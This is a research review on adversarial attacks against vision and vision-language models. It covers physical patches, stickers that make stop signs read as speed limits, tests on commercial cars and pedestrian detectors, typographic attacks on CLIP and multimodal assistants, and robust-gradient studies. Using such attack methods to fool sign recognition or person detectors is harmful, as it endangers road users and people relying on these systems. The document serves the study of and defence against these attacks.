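Brown and colleagues designed a sticker that made a network 99% confident that a photograph of a banana showed a toaster. The sticker looks somewhat like a toaster, so the network might simply have named it instead of the banana. To check this, they also inserted a picture of a real toaster into photographs, and it changed the label much less often than the sticker did.

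"Adversarial Patch" explains that the patch works by being more "salient" than any real object. A training photograph may show several things but has only one label, so a network has to learn which item matters most. The paper predicts that a program that labels each object separately would find a toaster where the sticker is and label the rest of the scene as usual. The printed patch also had some effect on a photo-recognition app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The paper suggests that people who notice such a patch may take it for art.

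In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made smaller patches that covered 2% of the picture and none of the main object. They made one for each of 14 target classes and put it in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. The network classified the photograph as the target class in 74.1% of cases, but with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3% of cases. "Baseball" patches nearly always worked and "volcano" patches rarely did, perhaps because a volcano's overall shape matters more than its local texture. Each patch worked only on the network it was made for.

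Many of these patches contain fur, eyes or a rough outline of the target class. Zhou and Firestone's participants could often guess the machine's label from such patches, so people can often understand the cue as well as see it.

Karmon and colleagues doubt that the patches work by being salient. They followed the gradient to find which pixel changes would restore the correct label, then located the patch-sized square with the largest changes. With patches in ordinary colours, that square overlapped the patch in about 0.6% of cases by one measure and 5.4% by another. A square placed at random would overlap it about 2.7% of the time, so the gradient is a poor guide to where the patch is.

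The patch may still have a large influence, because the gradient shows where small changes would help, which need not be where the problem is. If a radio is drowning out a conversation, speaking up a little may help more than turning the radio down a little, even though the radio is the cause.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. A classifier for American road signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in 10 of the 15 photographs with stickers resembling graffiti, and in all 15 with stickers resembling abstract art. In video from a moving car, it gave the sign with the abstract art stickers that same label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs,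 labelled a stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

The researchers had cropped each picture by hand so that the sign was in the expected place. With less exact cropping, the art stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

These stickers are easy to see but don't obviously suggest a speed limit. Eykholt and colleagues chose the graffiti style because people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it, though they didn't test this on anyone. Karmon and colleagues find the attack unsurprising, since many road signs are little more than coloured rectangles on a plain background, and the stickers add more rectangles. A driver takes the stickers for something stuck onto the sign, but the classifier has to give one label to the whole picture, and its task doesn't require it to separate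 the sign from what is on it.

### The same attacks on commercial cars

These classifiers were research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. To find out how general this is, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; NDSS security conference, 2025). They reproduced three published attacks meant to stop a car from detecting a sign, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed the stickers on two publicly available models, then drove each car past the signs three times.

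Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect. The other two, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be one reason. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign 60 seconds after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only after driving past its position. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, independently. The chance that it works at all of them is

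0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

For fake signs, memory helps the attacker. If the car has only a 10% chance of detecting a fake sign at each moment, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

But memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks, since the one vulnerable car had it and the car without it resisted every attack. Much of the difference is probably due to the attacks transferring poorly from the substitute models to the cars' software.

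Printed patches still work against pedestrian detectors in research settings. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches 24 centimetres wide that hid the people wearing them from detectors in offices and corridors.

### Whether people notice patches

A few studies have asked people to judge patches, usually to show that a new attack is less conspicuous than older ones. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) reports 102 completed surveys in which people said whether a picture contained a synthetic patch. For *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning saw a clean and an altered picture side by side and tried to pick the altered one. They could also answer "both" or "neither". In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged single pictures as natural or not.

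| Study | What the figures show | Ordinary patch | Change designed to blend in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches* | Pictures said to contain a patch | 93.6% | 37.0% |
| *IAP* | Altered picture correctly picked out | 94.5% | 4.2% |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Pictures called natural and realistic | 19.0% | 80.7% |

In the first study, people also reported seeing a patch in 12.2% of unaltered pictures. In the third study, participants called pictures with faint perturbations natural 77.3% of the time, so a large change can look as natural as a faint one if it suits the scene. The 114 participants in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) compared how natural patches looked, and some found the new patches more natural than real images.

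These studies confirm that people notice ordinary patches, but they don't measure whether the patches distract them. Researchers could test this by timing people as they name the main object, once with an adversarial patch beside it and once with an equally colourful ordinary sticker. No one seems to have run such experiments with patches, but psychologists have long run similar ones with written words.

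### An apple labelled "iPod"

An attacker can also mislead some models with pen and paper. The image-text model CLIP labelled an apple an iPod after someone put a handwritten "iPod" note on it (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). With the word "iPod" printed eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2% (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*).

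CLIP learned from pictures and text on the internet, and some of its units respond both to a thing and to its name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a unit that responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank.

But shared units can't be the whole explanation, because people have similar neurons and can still tell an apple from a label on an apple. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites single neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person's face, written name and spoken name.

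Written words are also a useful, non-robust feature that people who can read understand, if the permitted changes include adding a note to the scene. Words in a photograph often match its caption, so they presumably help a model like CLIP, but anyone can add misleading text.

### How people handle a misleading word

In a picture-word interference experiment, people name a picture and try to ignore a word printed over it. A picture of a banana, for example, might have the name of another fruit across it. Bürki and Madec (2023), in *Picture-word interference in language production studies*, showed 45 people 90 pictures five times each, four times with a distracting word and once with a row of Xs.

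People were slower to name pictures with words than pictures with Xs, and slower still when the word belonged to the same category as the picture, so they must have processed the words to some extent, including their meanings. But they gave the correct name in 94% of the 20,250 trials. They said a different word from the intended one in 766 trials. Even if all 766 errors were the printed word, people would have read it out in under 5% of the trials with a word.

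The participants had studied the pictures and their names beforehand, which probably helped them. Still, the results show that a misleading word can influence people without determining their answer. A correct word helps, and people respond fastest when the printed word is the picture's name, according to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production*.

The influence of words also depends on experience. In the related Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word names another colour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that children who can't yet read show little of this effect, which grows as reading becomes automatic.

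### The same cue with different weights

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. For example, a clock might have a note that reads "taxi". The model had to choose between the object and the word. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note. Across 99 models of the same general type as CLIP, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes lowered it more.

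The table also includes models that answer questions about pictures. These combine an image component with a language model. For LLaVA, the number in brackets is the language model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Correct with the word covered | Correct with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336 version) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA (7) | 97.5% | 58.4% |
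| LLaVA (13) | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA (34) | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All three LLaVA models use the image component of the CLIP version in the second row. That CLIP version was right on only 33.9% of the photographs with visible words, while the largest LLaVA was right on 84.9%. In at least half of the photographs, the image component must therefore have passed on enough information to identify the object, even though CLIP chose the word. The difference was in how much the final answer depended on the object and how much on the word.

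The comparison isn't exact, because LLaVA is asked what the picture shows, while CLIP only compares the picture with descriptions. A larger language model doesn't always help, as the two smaller LLaVAs did equally well. Versions of a single CLIP design got between 68% and 92% of the photographs right, depending on which pictures and captions they had learned from. Westerhoff and colleagues did not test people on these photographs, so we can't say how far GPT-4o is from human performance.

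In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of the Stroop task. When the word named a different colour from the ink, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time but the ink colour only about 20% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP named the ink colour correctly about 78% of the time. The model can therefore detect the ink colour, but a legible colour word usually overrides it.

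Instructions can change a model's accuracy, though not always as intended. When asked a short question about ink colour, Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions in words, named the ink correctly in 60.0% of the images where the word and ink colour conflicted. With a longer prompt that included an instruction to ignore the written word, its accuracy was only 31.1%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it. Across nine other phrasings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

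### A text that people can read and models miss

Weighting doesn't explain every difference between people and current models. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) used 300 images in which two texts occupy the same space, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people read both texts correctly in 96.0% of the images.

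Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text in 80% to nearly 100% of the images, but none read the shaded text in more than 1%. The models did no better when they were told that there were two texts and that they should ignore the outlines. Some got a few letters right and guessed the rest, but most of their attempts had nothing to do with the shaded text. The models seem to have failed to extract the cue, since a model that had read both texts could have reported both.

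The models can read the shaded letters when the outlines are gone. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the images from 512 to 64 pixels across, the thin outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of the images. People could no longer read the outlined text either. At full size, the outlines seem to keep the models from using coarse information they can use when it appears alone. The human readers had unlimited time and could view the screen from any distance. Some may have separated the two texts by squinting or stepping back, which blurs thin outlines much as shrinking the image does.

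## Gradients of robust models that people can recognise

Researchers have to put two visible cues in conflict to find out which one determines a model's answer. The input gradient shows more directly what a model responds to, because it covers every pixel value at once.

### The gradient as a picture

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradients of standard and robust networks as images. They cut off extreme values, rescaled the rest to fit the range of ordinary pixels, and did no other processing. The gradients of standard networks looked like coloured static, while those of robust networks followed the edges of the photographed object. The researchers judged this by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

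Their linear classifiers for handwritten fives and sevens suggest a reason for the static. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. Only the standard classifier gives weight to barely predictive pixels, and those weights would show up as speckle over the whole picture.

Rescaling gradients for display hides a large difference in their size. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, added up the absolute values in the gradients of two vision transformers of the same design. The total averaged about 3,900 for the standard network and 37 for the robust one. A clear picture of a robust gradient therefore makes the pixels' influence look much stronger than it is.

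An outline of the photographed object also differs from a picture of another class, and a simple edge detector would draw the same outline without identifying the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" both for gradients that highlight the relevant parts of a picture and for gradients that lead towards recognisable pictures of a chosen class. The second meaning is more demanding and matters more for whether people can see the model's cues for a class.

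### Following the gradient a long way

Researchers test the second meaning by running an ordinary targeted attack with a very large limit on the perturbation. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) allowed a Euclidean length of up to 40 on ImageNet photographs, enough to change every pixel value by about 26 levels out of 255. The limit for the relabelled Restricted ImageNet pictures of Ilyas and colleagues was 3, or about 2 levels. On a standard network, the attack produced a grainy version of the original photograph, but on a robust one it produced features of the target class.

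In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this method to turn horses into zebras, sketches into realistic-looking animals, and random blurs into pictures of a chosen class. The blurs came from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, so they already had some of its typical colours and layout. Attacks that start from a photograph of something else are better evidence, because their new features have to come from the gradient.

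The Inception Score measures how confidently a standard classifier labels pictures and how varied the labels are. The generated ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. They did much worse than BigGAN on another measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can transfer to the classifier that does the scoring. A high Inception Score therefore doesn't show that the pictures look real to people.

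The pictures also tend to have the right parts in the wrong arrangement. One picture that Kaur and colleagues generated for "solar dish" contains several overlapping dishes. The network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate their ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network can have recognisable gradients without being very accurate.

Training on a huge variety of pictures doesn't seem to be enough to give a model recognisable gradients either. When Salvatore and colleagues followed CLIP's gradient from random noise towards "a photo of a bedroom", the result looked like noise, as it did when they used a string of random letters as the prompt.

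### Why robust training changes the gradient

One explanation, given in the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), follows directly from the theory of robust features. Robust models rely mainly on robust features, so their gradients show those features. Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical version for their model with two clouds of points, where the classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. This formula divides the distance between the class centres in each direction by the variance in that direction, so directions with little variance get a large share of the gradient even if the classes hardly differ in them.

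Their Theorem 3 states that robust training reduces the largest angle that the gradient can form with the line connecting the two class centres, over all possible positions of the centres. The example with one wide and one narrow direction shows the size of the effect.

| | Wide direction | Narrow direction | Angle to the line between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line between the class centres | 1 | 0.2 | 0° |
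| Gradient, standard classifier | 1 | 20 | 76° |
| Gradient, robust classifier | 0.96 | 5 | 68° |

If the centres could lie anywhere, the largest angle would be 79° for the standard classifier and 68° for the robust one. Robust training thus turns the gradient towards the difference between the average images of the two classes. But the average of all cat photographs is a blur, so a gradient that points towards it need not look like a cat. The theorem is about angles and includes no assumption about what people recognise.

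Srinivas and colleagues start from the directions in which real images vary. Some changes to a photograph of a cat produce another plausible photograph, in which the cat has turned its head or the light is different. Most other changes produce static. The plausible images form a manifold, a curved surface within the space of all images, and the gradient at any photograph splits into a part along this surface and a part that leads off it.

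Suppose someone adds very faint random noise with variance σ² to the photograph. The average squared change in the model's output is then σ²·‖∇f‖², where ∇f is the gradient. If the noise contains only changes that lead off the surface, the average is σ²·‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that leads off it. Dividing one by the other gives

sensitivity to off-surface noise / sensitivity to all noise = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

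Their first theorem shows that a model ignores faint off-surface noise if and only if its gradient lies along the surface. Because the two properties are equivalent for faint noise, a full explanation must also cover why robust training should produce them.

One proposed explanation is that robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, but a network that classifies photographs needs to be sensitive only to the ways in which photographs differ. It can give up its other sensitivity without losing accuracy. According to *MAGIC* (2022), earlier work by Kim and others similarly conjectured that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the surface of real images.

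Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at increasing strength. At first the networks became less sensitive to off-surface noise, while their sensitivity along the surface stayed about the same. With stronger training, they also lost sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients were most like the recognisable ones at intermediate strength, so more robustness doesn't always make gradients more recognisable. The experiments fit the proposed reason, but Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect.

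They also prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero in any part of the image that is unrelated to the label, such as a background that is equally common for cats and dogs. To see whether trained networks behave similarly, they added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust network.

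The two explanations differ on whether the static in a standard gradient contains cues. In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, it can consist of narrow directions that help to separate the classes. In the account of Srinivas and colleagues, real images don't vary at all in the off-surface directions, so those directions contain no information about the class. Their measurements may not distinguish the two explanations. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. It probably discards very faint variation, so a faint but predictive pattern could count as off the surface. The success of the networks trained on relabelled images suggests that at least some of the static is predictive.

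Keeping an altered image within the range of plausible images doesn't guarantee that the change is meaningful to people. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which adversarial images stayed within that range and still fooled classifiers.

### Without adversarial training

Recognisable gradients are not a peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues found them with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image:

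f̂(x) = average over ε of f(x + ε), where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with added noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, half the pixel range. The smoothed classifier averages predictions over noisy copies of an image. They couldn't compute this average exactly, so they estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies at each step of the attack. Features of the target class appeared in the images, as they do with adversarially trained networks. The attack tended to produce one coherent object with σ = 1, but scattered features of the class across the image with σ = 0.25. Strong noise hides faint patterns, so a smoothed classifier can hardly depend on them.

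Another approach uses 1-Lipschitz networks, in which moving the image by some distance can change the output by at most that distance. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) links the robustness of these networks to explanations that agree better with human reasoning.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network only on unperturbed photographs and added the size of the gradient to the training loss. The network kept 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Its gradients looked much like those of the adversarially trained network. The penalty worked only in networks whose units respond smoothly to their inputs, which may be why earlier attempts had less success. Making the network less sensitive overall was enough to change how its gradients looked, even though the training included no information about which patterns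 people can see.

### Whether recognisable gradients make a model robust

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained classifiers to have gradients that point towards recognisable images, without showing them any perturbed ones. The loss was

cross-entropy + λ · Σ_t [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ].

Here f_t is the score of class t, g(x, t) is the direction its gradient should have, and λ sets the weight of the added term. That term is zero when the two directions agree, because their cosine is then 1. It depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size, which rules out the explanation that the training just made gradients small.

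No one knows the correct directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. The simplest takes one arbitrary training picture for each class and points from the current image towards it. Another uses the average picture of the class. A third uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step and can estimate which changes make an image more probable. By Bayes' rule,

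∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x),

so subtracting the direction that makes the image more probable in general from the one that makes it a more probable cat leaves what is specific to cats.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18.

| Training | Untouched | Attack of length 0.5 | Attack with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
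| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Against a larger attack, of length 1, the network guided by the diffusion model kept 30.4% accuracy, more than either adversarially trained network. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, its accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 was 66.0%, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. Raising λ increased both the robustness and, judging by eye, the resemblance to the target classes.

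These results show that training for such gradients can make a network robust, but not that recognisability is the reason. As in the scrambling example, a network that ignores where pixels are would become just as robust if it were trained on scrambled photographs and target pictures, but its gradients would look like static. A more likely reason is that the direction towards a fixed picture hardly changes when the image changes slightly. If training aligns the network's gradient with that direction, the gradient should also change little, which makes the network harder to attack.

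Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a similar result with even less information about the classes. They trained a network to concentrate its gradient on the edges in each photograph, which show where objects end but not how a cat looks different from a dog. They found that this alone made the network significantly more robust.

### By eye, by score or by participants

Tsipras et al., Kaur et al. and Ganz et al. all judged by eye whether gradients were recognisable. Ganz et al. write that no quantitative measure existed, and that there are countless equally good ways to make a picture look more like a given class. Researchers who look at pictures from their own models also know which class they are supposed to see, which makes a vague shape easier to recognise.

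Srinivas and colleagues used a numerical score instead of judging gradients by eye. They compared each network's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it a more probable member of its class, and measured the similarity with LPIPS. This distance agrees well with people's judgements of similarity between photographs, but it may not do so for pictures of gradients. The diffusion model's direction also includes changes that make the image more realistic in general, which Ganz and colleagues had subtracted.

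A score computed by a network can depend heavily on which network is used. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that reconstruct the faces of people in a network's training data by following the network's gradient. A face generator keeps each reconstruction looking like a face, so the test is whether it looks like the right person. For reconstructions from one adversarially trained network, a standard evaluator identified the right person in 43.0% of cases, while a robust evaluator did so in 90.1% of cases on the same images. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth.

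They also found that attackers could generally recover more of the training faces from more robust networks. A formula fitted to three older privacy defences predicted the results for other defences and training methods poorly under the usual evaluation (a pseudo-R² of 0.317). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.740 with stronger attacks and the robust evaluator. The finding fits the idea that robust gradients contain more visible structure, but the robust evaluator may simply share the attacked network's biases. The same concern applies to the measure of perceptual distance that Zaher and colleagues build from the internal activations of robust networks. It may be useful for generating images, but it can't provide independent evidence that robust networks see as people do.

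Fel tested whether heat maps of the image regions a network relies on help people understand the network. Many of these maps are computed from gradients. Fel reports that they were of little use in complex cases but good enough to reveal biases in simpler ones. The tests measured how useful the maps were, not whether people could recognise a class in them, but they show that a picture can look meaningful without helping anyone understand the model.

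The choice of gradient matters as well. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same. One way is to add the same quantity h(x) to the scores of all classes. The softmax cancels it, so every probability is unchanged, but the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of h. If h measured how much an image resembles a sailing boat, the score gradients for every class would seem to point towards boats. Adding h would work on a robust classifier too, because it also leaves the probabilities for perturbed images unchanged, although *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* holds that adversarial training protects against such manipulation. It does not affect gradients of the loss, which Tsipras and colleagues drew. Kaur and colleagues followed the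 gradients of scores, partly because the pictures looked better.

### New cues, or fewer old ones

A recognisable gradient may mean that robust training has taught a network to use the cues people use, or that the network already used them and has stopped using some others. In the two-direction example, both classifiers give the wide direction about the same weight. The robust classifier's gradient looks different only because that classifier gives much less weight to the narrow direction.

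The same could be true of real networks. The standard transformer's gradient was about 100 times as large as the robust one's. If only a hundredth of it followed visible shapes, the standard network would respond to those shapes about as strongly as the robust one does, but static would hide them in any picture of the gradient. Comparing the visible parts of both gradients before rescaling would help test this.

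Researchers had earlier obtained recognisable pictures from standard networks by adding rules to the search that discourage static. This suggests that standard networks respond to visible cues too, although the rules may make the pictures look more natural. Ilyas and colleagues object that such rules hide patterns the network uses. In their view, as long as a standard network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

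Removing cues can't fully explain pictures in which a zebra's stripes appear on a horse, because a network must respond to stripes before its gradient can add them. But people can recognise cues that they don't rely on. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one kind of robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, following its gradient changed the background instead of the animal. People can see the grass behind a zebra, but they don't call a horse a zebra because of it.

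A gradient also shows only which changes would raise or lower a class's score, not where the model places the boundary between classes. Robust models can have recognisable gradients and still place that boundary differently from people. Reznik and colleagues tested four models on images designed to make pairs of robust models disagree, and none matched people's choices significantly better than chance.

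## Images altered with robust models, tested on people and brains

When researchers follow a robust model's gradient far enough, they can see the target class appear in the picture. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how much a photograph has to change before other people see the new class too. They took photographs from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are all kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab, and perturbed them using projected gradient descent on four ResNet-50s. One was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained with perturbations of Euclidean length 1, 3 and 10. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes, with no time limit.

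### Changing what people report

In the first experiment, the attack only had to lower the model's confidence in the correct class. Perturbations of length 30 from the standard model had very little effect on people. With perturbations of the same length from the robust model trained at length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. But someone guessing at random among nine answers would also be wrong 89% of the time, so this result doesn't show whether people saw something else in the image or just couldn't recognise it.

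In the second experiment, Gaziv and colleagues perturbed each photograph towards each of the eight other classes. With perturbations of length 30, people chose the target class 60% of the time, whereas guessing would give 11%. If people guessed whenever they did not recognise the target class, they recognised it in about 55% of trials. Perturbations from the standard model did not move answers towards the target.

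The size of the change can't explain the effect. As a baseline, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with one from the target class and scaled the change down to the same length as the adversarial perturbation, which had no effect on people's answers. Random noise also had little effect. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that noise of length 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, which is within the margin of error. It also reports that perturbations of length 20 were about as disruptive when people saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds as for 200, so the effect doesn't depend on a brief glimpse.

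The method also worked on casual photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target class 55% of the time. When the attack started from random noise, they chose it 70% of the time, even though some of the resulting pictures were unconvincing. Noise contains no animal to compete with the new one, so a rough likeness may be enough when people must choose one of nine answers.

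The result for the standard model doesn't contradict the slight bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found, because they attacked several networks at once and had people compare two versions of one photograph. Such a small bias could easily disappear when people name the animal in a single picture. The comparison between standard and robust models may also be uneven. An attack doesn't have to make the largest change allowed, and a much smaller change fools a standard model, so the standard model's perturbations may have stayed below the limit.

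Training a model on larger adversarial perturbations did not always make the perturbations it produced more effective on people. The model trained with perturbations of length 1 did worse than the one trained with length 3, but the model trained with length 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given perturbation size. People also needed perturbations about twice as large to make errors as often as a second robust network. Reznik and colleagues point out that a partial match between a model and human vision could be enough for the model's altered images to affect people, so success in these experiments doesn't show that the two have the same boundaries between categories.

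### How large a length of 30 is

The earlier experiments on people limited how far each pixel value could change, while Gaziv and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a picture with 150,528 values, a limit of ε on each value allows a length of at most

(ε / 255) × √150,528 ≈ 1.52 × ε.

The table converts the limits for a picture of this size. The last column gives the change in each pixel value if the perturbation is spread evenly.

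| Limit | Euclidean length | Change in every value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest in Veerabadran and colleagues | 3.0 | 2 |
| People notice over 80% of perturbed photographs (Redgrave and Czajka) | 12.2 | 8 |
| Largest in Veerabadran and colleagues | 24.3 | 16 |
| Main results of Gaziv and colleagues | 30 | 20 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, main comparison | 48.7 | 32 |

The conversion gives only a rough comparison, because a limit on length lets the attack concentrate the change. An attack with a length limit of 30 can turn a square of about 17 by 17 pixels from black to white, or change a tenth of the picture by a quarter of the full pixel range, which could be enough to draw a new eye or muzzle. With ε = 16, by contrast, no pixel value can change by more than about a sixteenth of the range.

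Gaziv and colleagues call changes with lengths up to 30 "low-norm" because random noise of that size hardly affects recognition. They also point out that two natural photographs typically differ by about 130. But random noise is spread over the whole picture, and people can ignore it much more easily than a change that alters an animal's face. Their demonstration page notes that studies of adversarial attacks typically use lengths of 3 or less, while their main results allow up to 30.

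Tramèr and others had already objected to large budgets by showing that when the change to a photograph can have a length above 20, anyone can fool people without a model, by pasting in a small picture of the target object. Guo, Lee and colleagues cite this demonstration in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. The blended photographs don't answer the objection, because blending spreads a faint image of the target over the whole picture, whereas pasting concentrates the change in one place. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that human vision is fragile, but much better evidence that the choice of model matters, since both models had the same limit and only the robust one produced changes that people could name.

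### Images that divide people

Studies like these usually pool people's answers, but people can disagree about what a picture shows. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated pictures to bring out such disagreements. They worked mostly with handwritten digits, which a diffusion model generated while one or two classifiers steered it. There was no starting photograph or perturbation budget. One version steered toward images to which a single classifier assigned two labels, such as 3 and 7, with equal probability. The other steered toward images that one classifier labeled 3 and another labeled 7. The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting.

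After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 participants for 19,943 pictures. For nearly 80% of the pictures, at least four fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The researchers counted a picture as a success if each of the two digits also got at least 10% of the answers. But with about six answers per picture, one person choosing the other digit was enough to meet that condition.

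At first, the networks' uncertainty was a poor guide to people's uncertainty. One network, VGG, could help produce ambiguous digits, but the rank correlation between its uncertainty about a picture and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08. Further training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

Wei and colleagues then trained a separate network on each participant's answers and used pairs of these networks to generate digits that two particular people should read differently. In a test with 18 participants, the share of pictures on which the two people chose different target digits rose by only about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those disagreements, the share in the predicted direction rose by about 12 points. People may therefore have no single answer for a model to match near a boundary between categories, and part of the variation between them is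 predictable.

### Neurons that respond to very small changes

Guo and colleagues recorded how a monkey's brain responded to perturbed photographs. Their electrodes were in the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the visual pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each recording site picked up several nearby neurons. The researchers defined a site's sensitivity as

average over images x of [ max over δ within the budget of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ,

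where r is the site's firing rate and σ is how much that rate normally varies between photographs.

Guo and colleagues could not compute the gradient of a monkey's neuron, so they computed perturbations on a robust ResNet-50 instead. They recorded the monkey's responses to the perturbed images and retrained the model on those responses for the next day's session. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations of length 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. A better model might have produced more effective perturbations, so the measured sensitivity is a lower bound.

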